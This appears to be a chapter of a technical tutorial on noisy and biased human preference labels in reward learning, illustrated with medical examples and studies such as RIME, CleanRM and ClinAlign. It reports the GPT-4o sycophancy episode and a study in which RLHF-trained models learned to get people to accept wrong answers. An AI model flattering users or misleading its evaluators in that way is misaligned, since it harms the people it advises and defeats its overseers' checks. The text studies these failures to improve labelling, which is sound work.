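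An average flip rate can hide this problem. If a tenth of the questions have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have a rate of 5%, the average is only 10.5%. Correcting the recorded 46% with that average gives 45%, so the order remains wrong. A team should therefore calculate consistency separately for each type of question. Patients who misread the chart the same way each time will still look consistent, so someone also has to check that they understood it.

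### Building the flip rate into the loss

If the flip rate ε is known and roughly constant, the simplest correction is to replace Pᵢ in the cross-entropy loss with (1 − 2ε)Pᵢ + ε. With a flip rate of 20%, a recorded preference rate of 74% then corresponds to a true rate of 90%.

This change also limits how much one surprising answer can alter the model. In ordinary fitting, the size of each change is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. With the flip term, that factor becomes

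(1 − 2ε)P(1 − P) / [(1 − 2ε)P + ε].

The patient who earlier preferred the day with two episodes of low glucose gave an answer to which the model assigned a probability of 31%. With a flip rate of 20%, the factor falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the answer changes the weights about half as much. For an answer with a probability of only 1%, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.03. This protects well against a mistaken button press, but it also means that a sincere answer has almost no effect on the weights if the model assigned it a very low probability.

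Overestimating the flip rate exaggerates preferences. Suppose the true rate is 5% and a patient favours A 80% of the time, so A is the recorded choice 77% of the time. A team that assumes a rate of 20% will infer a true preference of 95% and a difference in reward of 2.94, instead of the correct 1.39. It makes sense to fit the model with several plausible flip rates and check whether the safety-related trade-offs change.

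### Simulated respondents and RIME

Researchers usually test corrections on simulated respondents, because they know the right answers and can choose how many to corrupt. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created a standard set of these respondents in *B-Pref*, because they considered repeated testing on people too slow and expensive, and a simulated respondent that never makes mistakes unrealistic. The set includes one that reverses answers at random, one that calls close options equal, one that skips pairs in which both options score poorly, and one that gives more weight to the end of each clip. Reversing just 10% of the answers could greatly reduce an agent's performance.

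Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, developed a method that tries to identify the wrong answers. It measures each answer's mismatch with the reward model as −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to that answer. The mismatch is 0.1 for an answer with a probability of 90%, 2.3 for 10% and 6.9 for 0.1%. The method works as follows:

1. Before asking any questions, it trains the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar situations. This gives the filter a better starting point than random scores.
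2. At each training step, it calculates the mismatch of every answer collected so far.
3. It keeps the answers whose mismatch is below a threshold. If the largest loss among trusted answers in the last update was 0.1, for example, the threshold is 2.35 plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance becomes less generous as training continues.
4. It reverses answers whose mismatch is above 6.9, which means that the model gave them a probability below 0.1%.
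5. It leaves out the answers in between and trains on the rest. An answer left out at one step can return at a later one.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other corrections on simulated robots, using answers of which 30% were wrong at random. The scores for walking are out of 1,000:

| Correction | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
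| None | 431 | 125 | 22% success | 9% success |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute-error loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting answers | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

*Label smoothing* trains the model to predict 95% instead of 100% for the recorded answer. This discourages overconfidence, but a wrong answer still trains the model toward the wrong preference. On most of the tasks, label smoothing did no better than leaving the answers uncorrected. The absolute-error loss, |y − P|, reduces the influence of very surprising answers, much as the flip term does.

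RIME did best on all four tasks, but it used far more answers than a group of patients is likely to provide, with 1,000 for the two-legged walker and 80,000 for the hammer. With only 500 answers for the walker, RIME scored 909 when 10% of them were wrong and 493 when 30% were.

A filter like this treats disagreement with the model as evidence of a mistake. Early in training the model has learned little, and later it mostly reflects common answers, so the filter can discard an unusual but sincere preference. If most patients with Parkinson's disease would accept mild confusion to stop a tremor, the filter might reverse the answers of the few who would not. On questions of value, the team should ask the patient again about a suspicious answer and never reverse it automatically.

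### A test with less convenient errors

The wrong answers in the RIME experiment were scattered at random. Li and colleagues tested whether the method also works when errors follow a pattern. They used three simulated robots, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged walker, and made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers wrong. At each error rate they changed only which answers were wrong. In one version, the errors fell on pairs that differed greatly in the force the robot applied at its joints. In another, they fell on pairs that looked alike and that the reward model was also unsure about. RIME's average scores over five runs at two of the error rates were:

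| Robot and share of wrong answers | Random errors | Errors on pairs with different forces | Errors on similar, uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 10% | 848 | 905 | 762 |
| Two-legged walker, 30% | 363 | 625 | 369 |
| Half-cheetah, 10% | 652 | 642 | 562 |
| Half-cheetah, 30% | 473 | 440 | 295 |
| Four-legged walker, 10% | 575 | 568 | 326 |
| Four-legged walker, 30% | 313 | 216 | 156 |

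With 40% wrong answers, the half-cheetah scored 309 when the errors were random and almost zero when they fell on similar, uncertain pairs. When 10% of the answers were wrong, RIME did worse with patterned errors than with random ones in 83% of cases across all the patterns tested on these robots. Individual differences in the table are uncertain, though, because scores varied a lot between runs. The 575 for the four-legged walker, for example, has a standard deviation of 270.

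Some patterns of error were easier to handle than random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn that answers about pairs with very different forces are often wrong. Errors on pairs that look alike also tend to do less damage, because similar behaviour usually has a similar reward. The harmful errors were mostly on pairs for which the model's predictions were uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

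Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. At least one of the three beat RIME in 94% of the half-cheetah settings, 63% of the two-legged walker settings and 56% of the four-legged ones. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the half-cheetah result is clear evidence that filtering did harm. RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain, was the most stable of the three. SURF was the worst overall, possibly because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs and so may multiply early mistakes.

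The researchers designed these errors themselves instead of collecting them from people. A human respondent cannot know which pairs a reward model is uncertain about, although close cases may be hard for both people and models. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often non-experts make such errors to later user studies.

In one test with an AI model as the respondent, a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared images of a cart balancing a pole and answered 46% of the questions wrongly. The agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well, scoring −201, where zero is best. With the same share of errors scattered at random, it scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked almost the same, so they did little harm. A team can therefore tell little about how good the learned reward will be from the overall error rate unless it also knows which comparisons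 were answered wrongly.

### Whether simulated respondents resemble people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared a simulated respondent with a real crowd. They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries to judge pairs of clips of a simulated robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and their most common answer became the crowd's answer. The simulated respondent always chose the clip with the higher benchmark reward. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained directly on that reward.

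| Task | Crowd and simulated answers that matched in the first round | Score after the first round: crowd, simulated | Score after the last round: crowd, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.60 |

The crowd's answers were at first more useful than the simulated ones, even though many of them differed. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call two clumsy attempts equal, while the simulated respondent always chose between them based on a tiny difference in reward. After the last round, the agents trained on the crowd's answers performed worse than those trained on simulated answers, perhaps because people could no longer see the small differences that still affected the score.

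If each person independently gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, the majority of 50 people would be wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs, so individual carelessness does not explain the mismatches well. The rest must come mainly from ties, very close pairs, and cases where people in general judged differently from the benchmark. As training went on, people agreed with one another more, but the benchmark scores of the agents they were training fell behind. The agent that the crowd trained to walk learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground.

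The pairs that people disagreed about were also worth keeping. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 pairs that people agreed about most. The walking agent scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for one trained on 100 random pairs. The standing agent also did worse, and the running agent did about the same. A medical team that kept only the questions on which patients agreed might likewise lose useful information about close trade-offs.

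People can also teach an agent better than the benchmark reward does. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot learned considerably more from human answers than from simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, a useful hint that the benchmark reward did not provide.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, examined human comparisons from two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the benchmark reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues interpret this as extremely noisy labelling.

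But carelessness alone should not push the rate above 50%, because someone who ignores the clips and guesses will still match the benchmark half the time. The 55% figure could be chance if the dataset is small. With 100 answers, guessing would produce a rate at least that high almost one time in five, but a rate of 60% or more only about one time in 35. If it is not chance, people were using some standard that tends to give the opposite answer to the benchmark on these clips. For example, they may have preferred smooth movement while the benchmark rewarded the pen's position. They may also have judged the quality of the decisions instead of the total reward in each clip, or their beliefs about what the agent could do may have influenced them, as Dandekar and colleagues found with self-driving cars.

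The scores of policies trained on these datasets do not establish whether most of the answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen tasks, which seems too high for training on mostly wrong answers. However, the method also learned these tasks by imitating the recorded actions, which may account for much of its success.

In a small experiment in the RIME paper, Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward that experts had written by hand, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 answers. If 40% of the answers had been wrong at random, each would have provided at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 about three bits. That is enough to pick one option out of eight,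 which seems far too little to teach a backflip. The students' answers probably contained much more information than the 40% figure suggests, either because most of the contradictions were on pairs of nearly equal quality or because the students had a different but workable idea of a good backflip.

Simulated respondents are still useful for finding faults in an algorithm before patients are asked to take part, but good results with them do not show that the method will work with people, as Zhou and Biyik found when they turned to a real crowd. When patients' answers contradict a clinical score, a team should first show them some of the disputed pairs and ask what they were judging. A patient who says "I misread the chart" has made an error the team can correct, while one who says "I would rather have a worse reading than wake up four times a night" has identified something the score leaves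 out.

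## Finding biases that more answers will not remove

Random flips that reverse fewer than half of the answers weaken a recorded preference but leave the better option ahead. A *systematic bias* pushes many respondents the same way, so it can put the worse option ahead.

Suppose answer A to a medical question is worse than answer B by 1 unit of reward, but A is so well written that every respondent overrates it by 1.5 units. A then appears better by 0.5 units, so under the Bradley–Terry model each respondent has a σ(0.5), or 62%, chance of picking it. If the two answers were equally well written, the chance would be σ(−1), or 27%.

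Collecting more answers only makes the wrong result more certain:

| Number of answers | Likely range of A's share of the votes | Chance that B gets more votes than A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% to 92% | 13% |
| 100 | 53% to 72% | Under 1% |
| 10,000 | 61% to 63% | Practically zero |

Surface polish can also bias comparisons of things other than text. In intensive care, a heavily sedated patient looks more peaceful than a lightly sedated one. Relatives who compare recordings of a patient from two different days may therefore prefer the heavier sedation, even though it can keep the patient on a ventilator longer.

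A team cannot detect the bias from the votes alone, because an answer that really was better by 0.5 units would also win 62% of them. A team that suspects polish can measure its effect by showing respondents plain and polished versions of the same advice. If 82% pick the polished version, the effect is the logarithm of the odds, 1.5 units. Subtracting this from the observed 0.5 gives the true difference of −1. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 0.36 units.

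This test covers only the features the team thought of. It also doesn't show how much of the effect is a mistake, since clear writing helps patients follow good advice.

### How lay people judge inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people notice when medical advice is wrong. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers chose 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Each person read ten answers.

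In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
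| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

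But the "low accuracy" group was loosely defined. An answer went into the group if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been acceptable. At least three of the physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while ratings from physicians who didn't know the source showed no significant difference. The doctors' replies were also a weak standard, because readers found them harder to understand than the AI's.

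A newer study gives lay people more credit. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about five health problems. Ten of the chatbot's replies were accurate and five were not. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less than the accurate ones. Even so, many people accepted the inaccurate advice:

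| Problem | Judged the inaccurate advice accurate | Unsure | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Child with a high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |

Fewer than half of the participants recognised the bad advice about chest pain, which can be an emergency. Those who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than the others.

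The table has only one inaccurate reply per problem, so the differences between problems may come from the particular replies. Denecke and Gabarron judged which replies were accurate themselves, without a clinician checking them. They had also asked an AI tool to write inaccurate replies, and such errors may be easier to notice than those a system makes when asked for accurate ones.

Participants in both studies rated one answer at a time. Seeing a correct answer beside a wrong one might help people notice the error, or both might sound equally plausible.

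### When physicians repeat the users' comparisons

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which people, mostly ordinary chatbot users, had picked the better of two AI answers. Three physicians then judged each pair independently. They agreed with the original choice only 60% to 64% of the time, while random guessing would agree about half the time.

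The physicians also disagreed with one another. All three chose the same answer for 55% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A rough calculation separates the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the profession as a whole favours one answer in each pair, and each physician independently departs from that view equally often. If two physicians agree 70% of the time, each departs from the professional view about 18% of the time. Users who match individual physicians 62% of the time must then depart from it about 31% of the time. Users therefore depart from the professional view more often than physicians do, but a single physician's label is also unreliable.

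Lyu and colleagues used the majority choice of the three physicians, which on the same assumptions would differ from the professional view only 9% of the time. A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that all three physicians share.

These figures do not show why users and physicians differ. Polished writing may have misled the users, or the users may have answered carelessly. They may also have wanted something that physicians value less, such as a short or kind answer.

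### Whether clinicians choose the safer answer

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) tested whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to safety. Clinicians compared pairs of AI answers to clinical questions without knowing which models had written them. They also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. In the 5,168 comparisons with the necessary ratings, the chosen answer was less harmless than the rejected one 4.0% of the time and no more harmless 46.0% of the time.

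The second figure sounds alarming, but it includes ties:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the two answers' harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy ratings differed, they preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These percentages may be too high, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may also rate it as safer.

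Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well features of the answers explained the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy. Combining all of these features with whether an answer refused to help or referred the patient elsewhere raised the score to 0.731.

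The difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is small, and the study counts completeness as a surface feature, even though leaving out a warning sign can injure someone. The rise from 0.551 to 0.731 is a better reason for concern, because it means that clinicians' choices also depend on things their safety ratings don't capture. The paper's ranking of AI models adds little to this argument, because the models were tested on different cases.

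Comparisons between equally safe answers can mislead a reward model, even though the tie does no harm when a person is choosing between the two. If the clinician picks the clearer answer, the model learns to reward clarity. Suppose it adds 2 to an answer's score for each point of safety and 1.5 for each point of clarity. An answer that loses one point of safety and gains two points of clarity then scores 1 higher. Few pairs in the original data involve this trade, but an agent in training can produce any number of answers that make it.

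### How training amplifies a bias

Training can turn a modest majority preference into the only answer a policy gives. If 62% of respondents pick answer A, the reward model scores A higher, and a policy that maximises only that score gives answer A every time.

How much damage this does depends on whether polish comes at the expense of quality. Suppose an agent can produce many candidate answers whose quality and polish each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores an answer as quality plus 1.5 times polish, and the agent gives the highest-scoring of 16 candidates. Compared with a random candidate, the chosen answer changes as follows:

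| How the agent chooses | Change in quality | Change in polish |
|---|---|---|
| By true quality, which is unrelated to polish | +1.77 | 0 |
| By the biased reward, with quality and polish unrelated | +0.98 | +1.47 |
| By the biased reward, with a correlation of −0.8 | −0.38 | +1.34 |

In the second row, the bias removes nearly half of the possible improvement, but the answers still get better. In the third row, the answers get worse as their scores rise. With these weights, quality falls whenever the correlation is below −⅔. A reward model can therefore seem useful on ordinary answers but do harm on a topic where the better answer is usually less appealing, which is one cause of over-optimisation.

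Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, is a clear case of such a conflict. An answer can both agree with a patient's belief and be accurate only when that belief is correct. If respondents tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training pushes the agent towards agreement, which harms the patients with the most dangerous beliefs.

A well-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

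OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had written in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

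OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. The evidence about the cause is therefore only suggestive, but the episode is good evidence about testing. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so it was a poor way to check whether the model had become too agreeable.

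Training on approval can also make errors harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether language models' answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. Training with a reward based on human preferences did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

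The participants worked under time pressure, and neither task was medical. But the result suggests that a bias may be larger after training than before, because the agent may have found new ways to be convincing. A team that measures a bias before training should measure it again on the trained agent's answers.

### Judging a system that outperforms the judges

Clinicians know more than lay respondents, but an AI system now outperforms clinicians on some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

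These figures limit how much a team can learn from a physician's disagreement with the system. On the hard cases, the system was wrong 17% of the time, so a physician could be right and the system wrong in at most 17% of cases. The system was right and the physician wrong in at least 47%. When exactly one of them was right, it was the system at least 79% of the time. If physicians marked down every diagnosis that differed from their own, most of those corrections would penalise correct answers or replace one error with another.

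The comparison has limits. Specialists would usually handle such cases in a hospital, and it is easier to recognise a correct diagnosis after reading the reasons for it than to make one. The results also concern questions of fact and do not justify letting the system decide what patients should value.

### Checking a small share of the labels

In the opening example, 30 answers from people who are not swayed by the polish would be enough to detect a bias that is not visible in the 10,000 votes. About 27% of these people would pick A, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points, which is far below the 62% among ordinary respondents. This is why it is useful to collect *expert-checked labels*, a small set of comparisons that qualified people judge again.

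The team should choose some of these comparisons at random, to estimate how common errors are. It should choose others where it suspects a bias, such as those in which a long answer beat a short one, because a random sample may contain too few of them.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to correct a much larger set. Their method allows the error rate to differ between items and between the two directions. For an item x, μ is the chance that a rating which should be positive is recorded as negative, and ν is the chance of the reverse. If the true chance of a positive rating is P, the recorded chance is

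(1 − μ − ν)P + ν.

The method has four steps:

1. A neural network guesses μ and ν for every item in the large set.
2. The method uses these guesses to correct each recorded rating r, which is 1 or 0, to (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. It compares the corrected ratings with the trusted ones, matching items with similar content, and adjusts the network until the two sets agree as closely as possible. The measure of disagreement comes from *optimal transport*, which calculates the smallest total change needed to turn one set into the other.
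4. It trains the reward model with a loss that uses the estimated error rates. If those rates are correct, the loss equals on average what error-free ratings would have given.

The same formula can correct the votes for answer A. The true chance of picking A is 27% and the recorded chance is 62%. If all the errors favour A, then μ = 0 and ν = 0.48, so 48% of the people who should have picked B picked A instead. The corrected votes then count as 1 for A and −0.93 for B, and their average is 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 0.93 = 0.27, which matches the true chance.

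The estimate of ν does not have to be exact, since any value above about 0.25 puts B ahead. A single flip rate that is below one half and the same in both directions could never put B ahead.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of rated chatbot answers, keeping 5% of the labels clean and corrupting the rest. Each score measures how much of the variation in clean test labels a reward model predicted. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

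| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all items | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the error rate vary between items. CleanRM's advantage over the best rival was smaller. A language model trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF rewards scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a safety test, with CleanRM's reward model and 0.67 with the uncorrected one.

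Pan and colleagues generated these errors with a formula rather than collecting them from patients or clinicians, and they used the datasets' original labels as the clean ones. The published method works with ratings of single answers, and they leave comparisons to future work.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1, and some serious biases do not meet this condition. The misleading glucose chart described earlier reversed 60% of answers in each direction, so its rates add up to 1.2. A team would have to redraw the chart and ask again.

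The method also treats the trusted labels as the truth. If the experts favour polished answers as much as everyone else does, their labels will have the same bias and the method will not correct it. The people who check the labels therefore need not only better qualifications than the original respondents but also better information or more time.

### What better labels are worth

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) measures how label quality affects training. It studies MedCalc-Bench, a set of tasks in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical risk score. The benchmark's designers used older AI models to help produce the reference answers, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

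Ye and colleagues produced new labels with five copies of an AI agent that could search the web and run code. In most cases, they kept a label only if at least four copies agreed. They then trained two copies of a small language model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones. Before training, both models answered 28% of 50 physician-labelled test cases correctly. Afterwards, the model trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other averaged 38.4%.

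Physicians supplied only the 50 test answers and did not relabel the training data. The researchers chose those 50 cases from the ones where the old and new labels differed most, so the gap of 13.5 percentage points is larger than it would be on typical cases. On 887 test cases the gap was 8.7 points, though most of those cases were scored against AI-generated labels. Only one physician labelled each of the 50 cases, so some of those answers may also be wrong.

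These labels were answers to calculations, not preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much a project would gain by correcting biased comparisons. It does show that a model trained on bad labels can partly overcome them but still performs worse than it would with better ones. A project could also save experts' time by comparing two independent sets of labels and sending experts the cases where they differ. The physicians agreed with the new labels on 37 of the 50 disputed cases and with the original labels on 10. This comparison can't find errors that both sets share, so a random check is still needed.

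### Written criteria

Respondents who have to check an answer against specific criteria are less likely to be swayed by polished writing. For advice about chest pain, a criterion might be "tells the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm". A well-written answer that leaves this out fails the criterion.

After relabelling the comparisons, Lyu and colleagues turned them into such lists, or *rubrics*. They gave a language model, GPT-5.1, each question, the two answers and the physicians' majority choice, and it drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician revised the draft and another checked the result, and they repeated this until both approved. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

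The work involved 111 physicians and took 632 hours at a cost of $15,172.80, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per comparison. If the 632 hours include everything, those 5.4 minutes covered three relabellings, a revision and a check, which is very little time for finding subtle clinical errors.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train a small language model, with another model judging whether each answer met the criteria. HealthBench is a test made up of realistic health conversations, and LLMEval-Med is a separate medical test:

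| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Rubrics drafted by AI | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement on the hard questions came with the AI drafts. The physicians' edits added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 on HealthBench as a whole, but the safety score fell by 3.6. This comparison doesn't measure everything the physicians contributed, because the AI had already used their choices to draft the rubrics. HealthBench also grades answers against written criteria, so it may favour models trained against such criteria.

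Physicians can't write rubrics for every question, so the researchers condensed the recurring criteria into 119 general principles, which an AI model used to write rubrics for new questions. Training on rubrics written this way for the original questions gave a score of 24.4 on the hard questions, and adding 16,872 more questions raised it to 27.2. At least on this test, principles that physicians have checked once can therefore be reused to write useful rubrics for many more questions.

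Criteria can also be biased. A model that has been shown which answer won may write criteria that justify the choice, even if people chose the answer for its polish. Writing the criteria before anyone sees the answers would avoid this, although nobody can anticipate every mistake.

### Separate safety ratings

Another remedy is to ask respondents both which option they prefer and how safe each option is. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the preference. They then refitted the Bradley–Terry model.

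This rule changed at most about 6% of the comparisons, because outright contradictions were rare. It did not affect the many ties on safety, where length and clarity could still decide the preference. A safer method is to judge safety separately from preference and count preferences only for options that reach a minimum level of safety, so that good presentation cannot make up for an unsafe answer.

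Where possible, a second clinician who sees each answer on its own should rate its safety, because a clinician who has just chosen an answer has a reason to rate it as safe.

### Giving respondents evidence

Respondents can also judge better if they can see the relevant facts. A lay person comparing two answers about chest pain could be shown the relevant part of a clinical guideline beside each claim. The physicians in the study by Ye and colleagues could look up the scoring rules. In most cases they also worked out their own answer without seeing either existing label, which kept them from simply approving one that looked right.

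General warnings that any answer may be wrong are a weak substitute, because they don't help a reader find the error in a particular answer. In the study by Denecke and Gabarron, some chatbot replies carried disclaimers, such as a statement that the advice did not replace a professional opinion. These had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

Respondents should normally not see who wrote an answer, because that information can introduce a new bias, as it seems to have done among the physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues. Someone independent of the agent should choose the evidence respondents see, because an agent rewarded for approval has an incentive to cite only what makes its answer look right. The team should test whether respondents who see this evidence catch more planted errors than those who don't.

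Some questions of fact eventually get an answer that doesn't depend on respondents. A biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis, and a later scan can show whether a treatment shrank a tumour. When an agent may have more information than anyone available to judge it, these results are better labels than people's opinions of how convincing its answer was.

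## Combining respondents who differ in reliability or in values

Two respondents may disagree because one is less reliable or because they want different things. An answer deserves less weight if it is unreliable, but not because it reflects an unusual preference.

When a respondent disagrees with the majority, the answers alone often don't show whether that person is unreliable or has different values. Suppose most patients in a Parkinson's project choose whichever treatment reduces tremor more. A patient who matches the majority only half the time may be guessing, or she may be choosing for mental clarity, which is unrelated to tremor in these questions. A patient who disagrees with the majority nine times out of ten may be reading the tremor scale backwards, or he may care most about a side effect that gets worse whenever tremor improves. With one answer to each question, a statistical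 model can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Weighting answers by reliability

Where a question has a right answer, the team can give each respondent k their own reliability parameter βₖ in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(k chooses A) = σ(βₖ(R(A) − R(B))).

Suppose two clinicians judge which of two doses is safer. The team knows that one dose is better by 1 unit of reward, but not which one. The first clinician has β = 2 and picks A, while the second has β = 0.5 and picks B. If A is better, the chance of these two answers is 0.88 × 0.38 = 0.33. If B is better, it is 0.12 × 0.62 = 0.07. If both doses were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is an 82% chance that the first clinician is right.

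A shortcut is to add the log-odds. Each answer shifts them by β times the gap, so the net log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 82%. Four clinicians with β = 0.5 would balance one with β = 2, whereas any two of them would win a majority vote against that one. The sum also assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent, but four who all learned the same outdated rule should count for little more than one.

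Estimating β is easy if the team has questions with known gaps. Someone who picks the better option 88% of the time when the gap is 1 has a β of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With twenty such answers, the margin of error is about 1.4 either way, so pulling each estimate towards the group's average makes sense until more answers arrive.

When the gaps are unknown, the team fits the rewards and the βs together. Each answer changes βₖ by η(y − P)(R(A) − R(B)), where η is the step size. If a respondent's current β is 1 and the model's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, P is 73%, so picking A raises β by 0.27η and picking B lowers it by 0.73η. Guessing at random therefore lowers β by 0.23η per answer on average, while picking A 90% of the time raises it by 0.17η. The team also has to fix the scale, for example by setting the largest β to 1, because the answers alone do not determine it.

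### Answers that are consistently reversed

A negative β describes someone who usually picks the worse option, such as a patient who thinks 10 is the best score on a pain scale. If the team knows about the reversal, these answers are as informative as correct ones.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method that learns positive, zero and negative values of β, which they call trust, while it learns the reward:

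1. It starts with a reward of zero for everything and the same small positive trust in everyone.
2. The first update therefore treats all respondents alike, and the reward moves towards the more common answers.
3. Trust then rises for people who agree with the reward, shrinks towards zero for people who guess, and becomes negative for people who consistently disagree. The method counts their answers in reverse.
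4. At every step, it rescales trust so that the largest value is 1 or −1, and it further reduces the influence of people whose trust is near zero.

The starting point matters because the data cannot determine the overall sign. Reversing every reward and every person's trust gives exactly the same predictions, but an agent trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what people want. The researchers ran 200 simulations for each of three groups of respondents and counted how often the method learned the right sign:

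| Simulated respondents | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
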